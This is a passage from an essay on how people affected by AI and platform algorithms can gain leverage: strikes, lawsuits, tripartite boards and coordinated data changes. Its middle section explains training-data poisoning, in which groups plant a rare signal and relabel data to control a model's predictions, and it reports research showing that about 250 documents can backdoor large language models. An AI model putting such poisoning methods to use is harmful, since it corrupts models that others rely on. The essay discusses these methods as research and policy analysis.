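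It is much less clear whether the companies changed how they dispatch orders. Eternal's chief executive, Deepinder Goyal, had argued that riders never saw a ten-minute timer, as Onmanorama (2026) reported. He also said that the average Blinkit order in 2025 travelled 2.03 kilometres in about eight minutes of driving, according to The Week (2026). That is about 15 kilometres an hour. If he is right, deliveries were fast because the warehouses were close to customers, and Blinkit could drop the slogan without changing anything else. But Ravi, the Delhi rider, described fines for late deliveries, which suggests that riders were under time pressure.

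Ten days after the announcement, Rediff (2026) quoted the Karnataka union as saying that riders had seen no meaningful change and that Blinkit's app still showed delivery times of under ten minutes. But NDTV's *Shoppers Don't Mind, Gig Workers Happy* reports that delivery times now reflect distance and traffic instead of enforced targets. Riders could help settle this by pooling their records of late penalties from before and after January. For now, the evidence shows a change in advertising, but it doesn't show that the strikers changed the purpose of the dispatch system.

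The strike probably worked by embarrassing the government rather than by reducing the companies' orders. A viral video about a rider's death added to the embarrassment, causing public anger shortly before the companies backed down. The earlier Blinkit strike around Delhi, which won back most of the old pay rates, had a narrower aim and was confined to one area. A local strike is easier to win because a company can only replace strikers with riders who are already close to its warehouses.

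### Changing what a model learns

Withholding data usually takes more people than withholding work. If 1 per cent of freelancers delete their profiles from a platform, it can train its model on the other 99 per cent with little effect on the result. The same 1 per cent can have much more influence if they stay and all change their data in the same way. This is algorithmic collective action, in which many people coordinate changes to the data they supply in order to change what a model learns. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, worked out how many people it takes.

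Suppose a platform trains a model to read freelancers' résumés and tag them with skills. A group of freelancers wants the model to tag them as database administrators. They agree on a planted signal, such as an unusual dash that they all insert in their résumés, and they change the label on each résumé to "database administrator". The calculation uses four quantities:

- α is the collective's share of the training data.
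- ξ is the share of everyone else's data that already contains the signal.
- Δ measures how strongly the ordinary data favour some other label for résumés with the signal. It is never more than 1.
- S is the collective's success, which is the chance that the trained model gives the chosen label to a randomly picked résumé once someone adds the signal to it.

If the model makes the best possible predictions from its training data, then

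S ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) × Δ × ξ.

In a set of 100,000 résumés, of which 1,000 belong to the group, α is 0.01. If one in 10,000 of the other résumés contains the dash and Δ is 1, the worst case, success is at least 1 − 99 × 0.0001, or about 99 per cent. This is because about 1,010 résumés in the training data contain the dash, and 1,000 of them are labelled "database administrator". Even 100 members would be enough for a 90 per cent success rate. But if one in 100 of the other résumés already used the dash, the guarantee for 1,000 members would fall to 1 per cent.

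Hardt and colleagues tested this on nearly 30,000 real résumés from a freelancing platform. They trained a small language model more than 2,000 times to predict up to ten computing skills, and inserted a rare dash after every 20 words in some résumés. When they also changed the labels, they could reliably control the model's predictions with fewer than 125 résumés, under 0.5 per cent of the training data.

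Changing only the text was harder. They had to alter about 10 per cent of the résumés that already had the target label, which was between 1 and 5 per cent of all the data. Even then, the model often listed the chosen skill without ranking it first. This matters because people outside a laboratory often can't choose their labels. A freelancer may be able to list her own skills, but a loan applicant can't choose whether the lender records her loan as repaid.

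Many dispersed groups also want a model to ignore information rather than learn a new signal. Market traders, for example, might want a lender's model to ignore whether an applicant has payslips. Hardt and colleagues show that a group can achieve this if its members supply the labels that would be most likely without that information. The guarantee is then S ≥ 1 − 2((1 − α) / α) × τ, where τ is roughly how much the information changes the likely outcome on average. If payslips change it by 5 percentage points, the formula guarantees 90 per cent success only when half of applicants join. A small group will struggle to make a model ignore information that helps it predict, although it can teach the model the meaning of a mark that hardly anyone uses.

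### Defences, rival groups and larger models

A company can make all this harder. The planted signal works because it is rare, which also makes it easy to find and delete. Some companies train with differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the model, usually by adding random noise. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) found that differential privacy weakens collectives, by an amount that depends on their size and the strength of the privacy protection. Users may therefore have to choose between more privacy and more influence.

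Other groups can also interfere. In the experiments in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), a second group acting at the same time could reduce the first group's success by as much as 75 per cent. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) sets out a theory of how the result depends on the groups' sizes and how far their aims agree, and *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) addresses the same problem.

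Sloppy coordination can hurt a group even when it has no rivals. *Sync or Sink* (2025) describes a group that was twice as large as another but made four times as many mistakes in carrying out its plan, and did worse. Labellers who work from home and have never met would find it hard to coordinate precisely.

Size may protect very large language models from the influence of small groups less than one would expect. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 documents planted in the training data could make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a chosen phrase. The number needed was nearly the same for a small model and for one trained on more than 20 times as much text. However, the experiment did not test subtler changes, such as making a model treat a group of people more fairly, and the largest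 model tested was much smaller than today's leading ones.

### DoorDash drivers and the decline button

In 2019 two drivers in Pennsylvania, Dave Levy and Nikos Kanelopoulos, noticed that when one driver refused an order from DoorDash, an American food-delivery company, the app offered it to the next driver for slightly higher pay. They started a Facebook group, #DeclineNow, and asked members to refuse any order that paid less than $7. The group had 40,000 members by April 2021, according to Bloomberg News' *DoorDash drivers game algorithm to increase pay* (2021).

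*Decline Now* (Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) calls this algorithmic collective action, but the drivers took advantage of a fixed rule rather than changing what a model learned, as in the résumé experiment. In the paper's model of the campaign, an order starts at $4 and gains 25 cents with each refusal, so it reaches $7 after 12 refusals. Each time, the app offers it to a random free driver, so a member gets the order only if 13 offers in a row go to members. If q is the share of free drivers who belong to the group, the chance of this is q<sup>13</sup>, which is one in 8,192 when half of them are members and still only about one in four when 90 per cent are.

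Non-members take the remaining orders, often at a price that members' refusals have raised. This is the free-riding Olson described, and it is worst where many drivers are waiting for work. Sigg and colleagues found that the strategy always raised drivers' average pay, but members did better than non-members only if there were few surplus drivers. When drivers are scarce, a driver can refuse the same order 12 times and then accept it for $7. At two orders an hour, she earns $6 more an hour than a driver who accepts them at $4.

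Few cities are short of drivers, so Sigg and colleagues suggest that members work in shifts. If 80 of a town's 100 drivers join and split into two shifts, 40 members and 20 non-members are on the road at any time. That cuts the number of drivers from 100 to 60, although it also lowers the members' share from four-fifths to two-thirds. The researcher Lindsey Cameron told Marketplace that the tactic could work, particularly in very small areas.

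Members say the campaign raised pay, but Bloomberg News found no reliable way to measure its effect. VICE's *Organized DoorDash Drivers’ #DeclineNow Strategy Is Driving Up Their Pay* describes a small test by a drivers' Facebook page. Drivers who chose their orders made $21.15 an hour before expenses, compared with $12.41 for those who accepted everything. This suggests that drivers earn more by being selective, but it doesn't show that the group raised what DoorDash offered, because a driver can be selective without belonging to a group.

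DoorDash's system seems to have shifted in the company's favour. DoorDash hides part of the tip on larger orders until the driver has accepted. According to KQED, the company says many drivers would otherwise repeatedly refuse deliveries. Drivers also told KQED that the lowest base pay had fallen from $3 to $2. The campaign could raise the pay offered to the next driver for a particular order, but DoorDash still set the starting pay and decided what drivers could see.

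### Retaliation and harm to others

Platforms can punish people who organise. Anjali S. notes that blocking organisers' accounts also discourages other workers, including non-union workers, from joining strikes. A rider who strikes by staying logged out is fairly safe, since she could be taking a day off. Freelancers who plant a signal, such as an unusual dash, are more exposed, because a company that finds it can identify everyone who used it.

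They may also gain less than people who took no risk. Once the model has learned the dash, an outsider who hears about it can add it to her own résumé. Hardt and colleagues let S stand for the value of the group's success to a member, c for the cost of joining and γ for the share of that value outsiders get anyway. Joining is worthwhile when S − c > γS. If success is worth $100 and outsiders get half of it, joining must cost less than $50. If a young group's success is worth only $20, that limit falls to $10, so somebody may have to pay people to join at first.

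#DeclineNow relied on shame instead. Its moderators suspended drivers who questioned the $7 rule, and one former moderator, Josie Lindström, said she had suspended hundreds. "It has to be all of us, or it doesn't work," she explained, though she later left because the atmosphere had become toxic. The law professor Veena Dubal thinks such pressure may have helped the group, but also points out that DoorDash can keep recruiting new drivers with bonuses. An agreed minimum price among self-employed drivers may break competition law as well.

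These tactics can also harm people outside the group. DoorDash says that coordinated refusals slow deliveries, which hurts customers and restaurants. If 1,000 freelancers teach a model to label them database administrators when they are not, clients will hire the wrong people and real administrators will lose work. Groups can use the same technique to correct an unfair score or to create a false one, though correcting an unfair score is much easier to justify.

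### How a class action works

An author with a $3,000 claim against an AI company cannot sensibly spend $300,000 on a lawsuit. In an American class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same kind of claim. A judge first decides whether the claims are similar enough and whether the people suing and their lawyers can represent the rest fairly. In a case about money, the other class members receive a notice and may opt out. The result binds everyone who stays in, and the lawyers take their fee from whatever they win.

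An opt-out class action solves most of the free-rider problem, because people belong to the class unless they choose to leave. Members also don't have to put their names to the complaint. The class can bargain by withholding a settlement, which would let the company end hundreds of thousands of claims at once.

### The authors' settlement with Anthropic

The thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024 (Associated Press, *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books*, 2026). Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries. Judge William Alsup ruled that AI companies could train models on books they had bought legally but could not use pirated ones (JURIST, *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion. Another judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave the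 settlement final approval on 20 July 2026 and overruled all 53 objections (Pawlak, *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court*, 2026).

Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports claims for 440,490 of the 482,460 eligible books, or 91.3 per cent. In a typical class action, by some estimates, fewer than one in ten members claim. After costs, each book should bring in about $3,127, half of which normally goes to the publisher if a publishing contract is still in force. Bloomsbury, which has 14,087 books on the settlement's list, could receive about $21 million.

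The settlement pays authors but gives them no say over future training. Anthropic has to destroy its copies of the pirated files, and authors can still sue over its future conduct because the settlement covers only what it did in the past. But Silicon Canals points out that Alsup's ruling on training still stands, although it doesn't bind other courts. Under that ruling, Anthropic can buy a novel and train a model on it without the novelist's permission.

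The settlement may still affect how developers get their data. It cost Anthropic about $3,100 per eligible book, roughly a hundred times the price of a new copy. Other companies therefore have a strong reason to buy books instead of pirating them, but less reason to ask authors for permission.

### Lawyers whom the members did not choose

The court appoints the lawyers for a class, and most members never meet them. In this case the lawyers first wanted 20 per cent of the fund and later asked for 12.5 per cent, or $187.5 million. The judge allowed $101.5 million. The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* says that months earlier she had pressed them for a clearer account of their fees. She protected the authors' money, but she could only approve or reject the settlement, so she could not add a right for authors to refuse training on their work.

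Members who disagreed could object or opt out. About 100 authors and publishers who opted out have brought their own lawsuits. The high claims rate shows that most members wanted to be paid, but nobody asked them whether they would have accepted less money in exchange for some control over training. Authors without a registered copyright had even less choice, because the settlement excluded them although Anthropic had downloaded their books too.

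The approval drew three appeals within six weeks. Two came from law firms that did not represent the class and were contesting the fee order. The third came from a class member who objected to the exclusion of unregistered books, among other things. Her appeal could delay payment to everyone else, which shows how much one dissatisfied member can harm the others, even when her complaint is reasonable.

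### A lawsuit that replaced a formula

A class action changed the automated formula that Idaho used to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. Many of these budgets fell sharply in 2011, and officials would not explain the calculation, saying that it was a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union's Idaho branch sued in 2012, and the case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, eventually covered about 4,000 people.

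The court made the state disclose the formula. Richard Eppink, one of the lawyers who brought the case, later said the state had thrown out two-thirds of its historical records before working out the formula, because they contained errors or made no sense. In 2016 the judge ruled that the formula was so unreliable that it violated people's constitutional right to fair treatment by the state. Under a settlement the court approved in January 2017, Idaho agreed to develop a new method and consult the people affected.

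The two cases ended differently mainly because Idaho's formula was itself illegal, so the remedy had to address it. Anthropic's legal problem was how it had obtained the books, which it could solve without changing how it trains its models. The Idaho class also had a constitutional claim because it was suing a state agency. Riders who think a company's pay formula is arbitrary have no such claim and would need a law that makes the formula itself illegal.

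The Idaho class members did not have to strike, organise or risk their benefits. But they waited five years for the settlement, which gave them a right to be consulted about the new method but not to vote on it.

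## Whether a tripartite board could govern an AI system

Unlike the people whose care budgets Idaho sets, Pune's porters vote on their rates through their unions, at least when the government fills their seats. The argument for giving people affected by AI a similar board has four steps:

1. Porters who carried sacks for a dozen merchants had no employer to bargain with.
2. A tripartite board gave them a counterpart and a binding say over their rates.
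3. People affected by an AI system have no employer to bargain with over it either.
4. A board could therefore give them a counterpart and a binding say over the system.

### How far the analogy holds

The porters had unions, and they could stop a market by leaving lorries unloaded. They also had no employer, but this can't be what won them a board. *A Rights based Approach to Formalization* (2026), a WIEGO paper, counts 940 million people worldwide who work for themselves and employ nobody, and very few of them have anything similar.

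Their boards also have less power than an AI board would need. A board sets the price of carrying a sack, but porters have never had a vote on whether forklifts are used. People affected by an AI system often want a say over the technology itself, and some unions have won one. TechEquity's *Take the Mic* (2025), a campaign group's review of ways for workers to influence technology, describes a contract that requires the Central Ohio Transit Authority to get the Transport Workers Union's consent before introducing driverless vehicles. Workers can therefore gain a binding say over deployment, though these workers got theirs through a contract with their employer.

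The third step is the weakest because it groups people by something they lack, and they may have little else in common. For example, a driver knows which company sets her pay, a claimant's dispute is with the state itself, and an artist may not know which developers used her pictures.

### Drivers, claimants and artists

Pune's board was helped by an organised union, merchants it could identify and charge, jobs it could count, a shared market, and a state that made the agreed rates binding.

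| Condition | Ride-hailing drivers | Benefit claimants | Artists and a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organised members | In a few places | Rarely | In some professions |
| Known payer | Yes, a few companies | No, only an agency with a fixed budget | Partly, if developers disclose their data |
| Countable transaction | Yes, every trip | Yes, every score | Not with most models |
| Shared place | No, but companies have contact lists | No, and privacy limits the use of the agency's list | No |
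| State willing to enforce | In a few places | Only if it will act against itself | Undecided in most countries |

Ride-hailing comes closest to the porters' market. Buhl (2026) reports in *California rideshare drivers join counterparts in unionization push* that drivers organised partly because they could not see how companies set their pay, which a board could govern. In Massachusetts, thousands of drivers rallied in November 2026 while their union negotiated its first contract, according to CBS News' *Massachusetts Uber and Lyft drivers demand better pay, protections* (2026). Susan's position in Nairobi is weaker because, although her trips are just as easy to count, a board there would also need a strong drivers' union and a government willing to confront the companies.

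The main difficulty for benefit claimants is that the officials with the deciding votes on a welfare board would belong to the government that wanted the system, whereas in Pune two officials can break a tie between porters and merchants. Funding would also be a problem. Amsterdam spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, so a 2 per cent charge on the project would have raised about €10,000, enough to pay a data scientist for a month or two. Claimants also have nothing they can withhold to put pressure on the government, since someone who stops claiming benefits harms only herself.

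Public agencies have given seats on AI bodies to people who were already organised. TechEquity describes an agreement between a public-sector union, Pennsylvania's governor and OpenAI that gives state employees a part in decisions about generative AI. Claimants would be better off with a separate council that they elected, with a budget set by law and the power to veto a deployment. A social audit could give this council its evidence.

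Artists are the hardest case. The Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement bars studios from using AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit or pay, and from making writers use AI, as *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) notes. But that agreement binds the studios that hire writers, and an illustrator whose pictures trained a model has no such relationship with its developer.

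A board would also have little to count, because nobody can easily tell how much a picture used in training contributed to a later image. Suresh and colleagues mention a design called SILO that could help by keeping some works in a separate store, which the model draws on only when it produces an answer. Creators could then withdraw their work or get credit for its use, and a board could charge for each use. However, the developer would have to choose this design, and artists have no say in that choice.

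Suresh and colleagues doubt that communities can meaningfully shape a general-purpose model, and they call this limit a "participatory ceiling". One cause is that developers have little reason to share control, partly because they are rarely liable for what others do with their models. A law could change that, but people would still struggle to judge a model built for every use.

Suresh and colleagues suggest that creators organise within their own field instead. A union such as the NewsGuild, which represents American media workers, could combine copyright claims, demand the removal of works from training data and license a collection to developers. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) recommends that regulators state that such bargaining does not break antitrust law. Collective bargaining would suit artists better than a tripartite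 board, because a licence does not require anyone to measure what each picture contributes.

### Proposals for a binding say

Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, object to participation that lets a company ignore or exclude people whenever it likes. They want the law to require that an independent party trained in involving the public take part in designing AI systems. Developers would have to disclose what participants said and how they used it, and participants could contest this.

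The proposal sensibly leaves open whom to include, because a hospital's system affects different people than a bank's does. But it does not specify whether the independent party could require a developer to make changes. If it could not, participants would still depend on the developer to agree to them.

Maas and Moreno Inglés also answer Himmelreich's objection that participation is too burdensome to justify. He argues that AI creates no new coercion, and they reply that people can no longer opt out of AI in medicine, finance and the courts. Their reply is a better reason to give people a say over a benefits score than over a chatbot, which most people can still avoid.

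Their other suggestion is to change who owns AI systems, for example through cooperatives in which drivers own the app. The drivers would not need an outside counterpart, but they would have to raise enough money to compete with Uber. Ownership is not an option for benefits claimants, because they cannot buy the agency.

Pandey and Saxena consider legal force necessary but insufficient, because officials would still have to document the participation and could again leave out whatever did not fit their categories. This is a serious problem for a duty to consult, but less so for a vote, because a majority against a system stops it however the minutes describe the discussion. However, a board that could vote only on pay could not act on a demand to scrap the system.

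Spain's government set up the International High-Level Expert Committee on Democracy at Work, whose *Towards a Right to Shape AI* (2026) proposes letting works councils veto AI systems that affect work. In the largest European companies, a system would need separate majorities on the company's board and its European works council. Suppose the board has 12 directors and the council has 20 delegates. If all the directors but only 10 delegates vote for new monitoring software, the proposal fails because 10 is not a majority of the delegates, even though 22 of the 32 people support it.

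The committee would also make companies identify everyone whose work contributes to their products, including data labellers abroad, so that they might be represented too. It suggests that people who supply data to AI companies should count as well. A labeller in Nairobi or an illustrator could eventually gain representation this way, but the committee admits that identifying all these people would be "immensely difficult".

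Other proposals cover a whole sector. A draft law from CWA (2026), an American communications union, would create a board to set minimum pay and benefits based on collective bargaining. The draft defines a sector loosely enough to include workers who share only an occupation or a region. Marshall and colleagues think the porters' model could easily be applied to platform work. They suggest that an online board could replace the platform companies, or that the law could make a tripartite board part of each company's governance.

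Australia already has a tripartite forum on AI at work, the AI Employment and Workplaces Forum, but the Australian Government's official directory classes it as a non-statutory advisory body. When announcing the forum's first ministerial meeting, Rishworth, the employment minister, said that tripartism "does not, and should not, involve a right of veto". Unions can use the forum to raise a problem early, but not to stop a deployment.

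### A board for ride-hailing drivers

Suppose a state with 70,000 drivers, about as many as Massachusetts has, creates a 15-member board with six seats for drivers, six for companies and three for the state. Maharashtra's government chooses the porters' representatives and often leaves their seats empty, so in this example drivers elect their own from lists that unions and other drivers' groups propose. Drivers with at least 100 trips in the previous quarter elect five. Drivers whose accounts a company closed in the past year elect the sixth, since they would otherwise lose their vote when they needed it. The state appoints a labour lawyer, an engineer and a passengers' representative. If the state leaves a seat empty for 60 days, a court fills it.

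Companies pay a levy of five cents on each completed trip, even if passengers pay drivers directly. At 1,000 trips per driver a year, the levy raises $3.5 million. Ten engineers and investigators at $150,000 each would cost $1.5 million, leaving $2 million for elections, representatives' time and help with appeals.

The board's engineers can see the rules for pay, trip offers and account closures, along with trip records without drivers' names. They can test a proposed rule on past trips. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* notes that Spanish law already entitles workers' representatives to the parameters and rules behind algorithms that affect working conditions. TechEquity adds that Spanish unions have an agreement with a food-delivery platform that also covers its training data.

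A company needs the board's consent to change how it calculates pay, offers trips, monitors drivers or closes accounts, but not to correct a map or to raise prices on a busy night under a formula the board has already approved. Driver members can also put an existing rule to a vote.

A change at one company needs a majority of the driver members. The other companies are competitors, so they do not vote on the change or see its details. A rule that applies to every company, such as a minimum payment per trip, needs a majority on both sides.

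The engineers publish the likely effects within 15 days, and the vote takes place by day 30. If the sides disagree, each makes a final offer and the three state members choose between them by day 45. This gives both sides a reason to make a moderate offer, and neither can win by stalling. The company may act at once on a safety threat, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the board approves it. Because the company can no longer change the rules alone, the drivers have a binding say, though not an absolute veto.

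Seattle offers a model for individual appeals. The city created a panel for drivers who had lost their accounts and contracted a drivers' union to run a centre that represented them for free. A study that TechEquity cites found that drivers with this help got the decision overturned in 80 per cent of cases. The centre may have taken on stronger cases, but the figure still suggests that companies had closed many accounts wrongly. A state law with its own protection against unfair account closures later replaced the city's scheme.

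If the appeals panel reverses 20 closures with the same cause in a quarter, the model board votes on whether the company may keep the rule that led to them. Either side can challenge a board decision in court, but the decision stays in force in the meantime.

### One decision, from proposal to result

Suppose a company pays drivers 90 cents a mile plus 30 cents a minute and wants to switch to $1.20 a mile plus 20 cents a minute. Drivers avoid long trips because they often return empty, so passengers in the outer suburbs wait too long, and the company wants to fix this.

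Under the new formula, a two-mile city trip that takes 16 minutes would pay $5.60 instead of $6.60. A 15-mile trip that takes 25 minutes would pay $23 instead of $21. If two-thirds of trips are like the short one and the rest are like the long one, average pay per trip stays at $11.40, and the company can truthfully say that the average hasn't changed. But a driver who does 100 short trips a week would earn $100 less each week.

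The engineers find this when they run the formula on last month's trips. The driver members reject the formula by four votes to two. The two who vote for it come from areas with many long trips and would earn more. The company then offers a minimum of $6.10 a trip, which halves the loss on short trips, and the drivers ask for $6.60, which removes it. The company's offer would cost the company an average of 33 cents a trip, and the drivers' proposal would cost it 67 cents.

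Suppose the state members choose the drivers' offer because it improves service in the suburbs without cutting anyone's pay. The company can adopt the formula with the $6.60 minimum or keep the old one. If it decides that 67 cents is too much, suburban passengers will keep waiting, so giving drivers a say can also hurt people outside the company.

### Delay, expertise and capture

Forty-five days is a long time for a company that can change its app overnight. The board could reduce the harm from this delay by letting any change that raises pay on every trip take effect immediately. Deadlines would be much harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because one round of training can change its behaviour in thousands of ways.

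Drivers can judge a pay formula without reading code if an engineer shows them how it affects pay in a typical week. *The Right to AI* describes WeBuildAI, a project in which non-specialists involved in a food-donation service helped to build the algorithm that distributed the food. The algorithm gave more priority to organisations in poorer areas. Time may be a bigger obstacle than knowledge, since many workers can't take time off for meetings, as TechEquity points out. The levy therefore pays for representatives' time as well as for engineers.

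Elections and seats filled by a court would make it harder for a government to capture the board, but a union could still capture it. A union that depends on the board for its appeals contract may hesitate to criticise it, much as Philadelphia's Area Wide Council depended on the city. The law could fix the union's share of the levy so that the board could not punish the union by cutting it. Suresh and colleagues also warn that powerful organisations can use participatory bodies to contain opposition. Published votes would help drivers notice this, but drivers would have to be organised enough to replace their representatives.

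### Borders and the people left outside

A company cannot move a Boston ride elsewhere to escape the board, and if it left the state it would lose all its business there. Labelling and model training can move much more easily. A national board could set conditions for selling a model in its own country, but it would struggle to control how a developer trained the model abroad. Until something like the Spanish committee's proposal exists, labellers in Nairobi would probably gain more from a supply-chain agreement that covered all of a developer's contractors.

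A board can also help its own members at other people's expense. *Corporatism for the Informal Economy* (Marshall, Shamir and colleagues, 2026) presents Pune's board as one that other places could adopt, but names social exclusion as one of its problems. Drivers' representatives could raise their members' pay by limiting new sign-ups, much as Maharashtra's gangs keep out other porters. The model board should therefore have no power to limit who may drive. People who rent someone else's account would still have no vote, although the pay formula affects them as much as anyone.

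### How the mechanisms compare

The table compares the main mechanisms as they usually work now, so the first row describes the porters' boards rather than the model board.

| Mechanism | Who speaks? | To which counterpart? | With what power? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tripartite boards | Union representatives whom the government appoints | Merchants, with the state holding the deciding votes | A binding say on rates while the seats are full, but none on technology | Merchants, through a levy |
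| Welfare funds | A few workers' representatives whom the government appoints | The state, which runs the fund | A minority vote on benefits | Companies or builders, sometimes with workers and the state |
| Supply-chain agreements | A workers' organisation or union federation | The company at the top of the chain | An enforceable contract on pay or safety, but rarely on the specification | Mostly the buyers |
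| Public input to model rules | People the developer recruits | The developer | Consultation | The developer |
| Public audit | The people the records describe, with trained auditors | The agency that keeps the records | Evidence, which binds the agency only if a law says so | The government, often late |
| Strikes, changes to data and lawsuits | Organisers, or lawyers whom a court appoints | The company or agency | Pressure, which binds only through a settlement or court order | Participants, through lost income, or lawyers, who recover their costs if they win |
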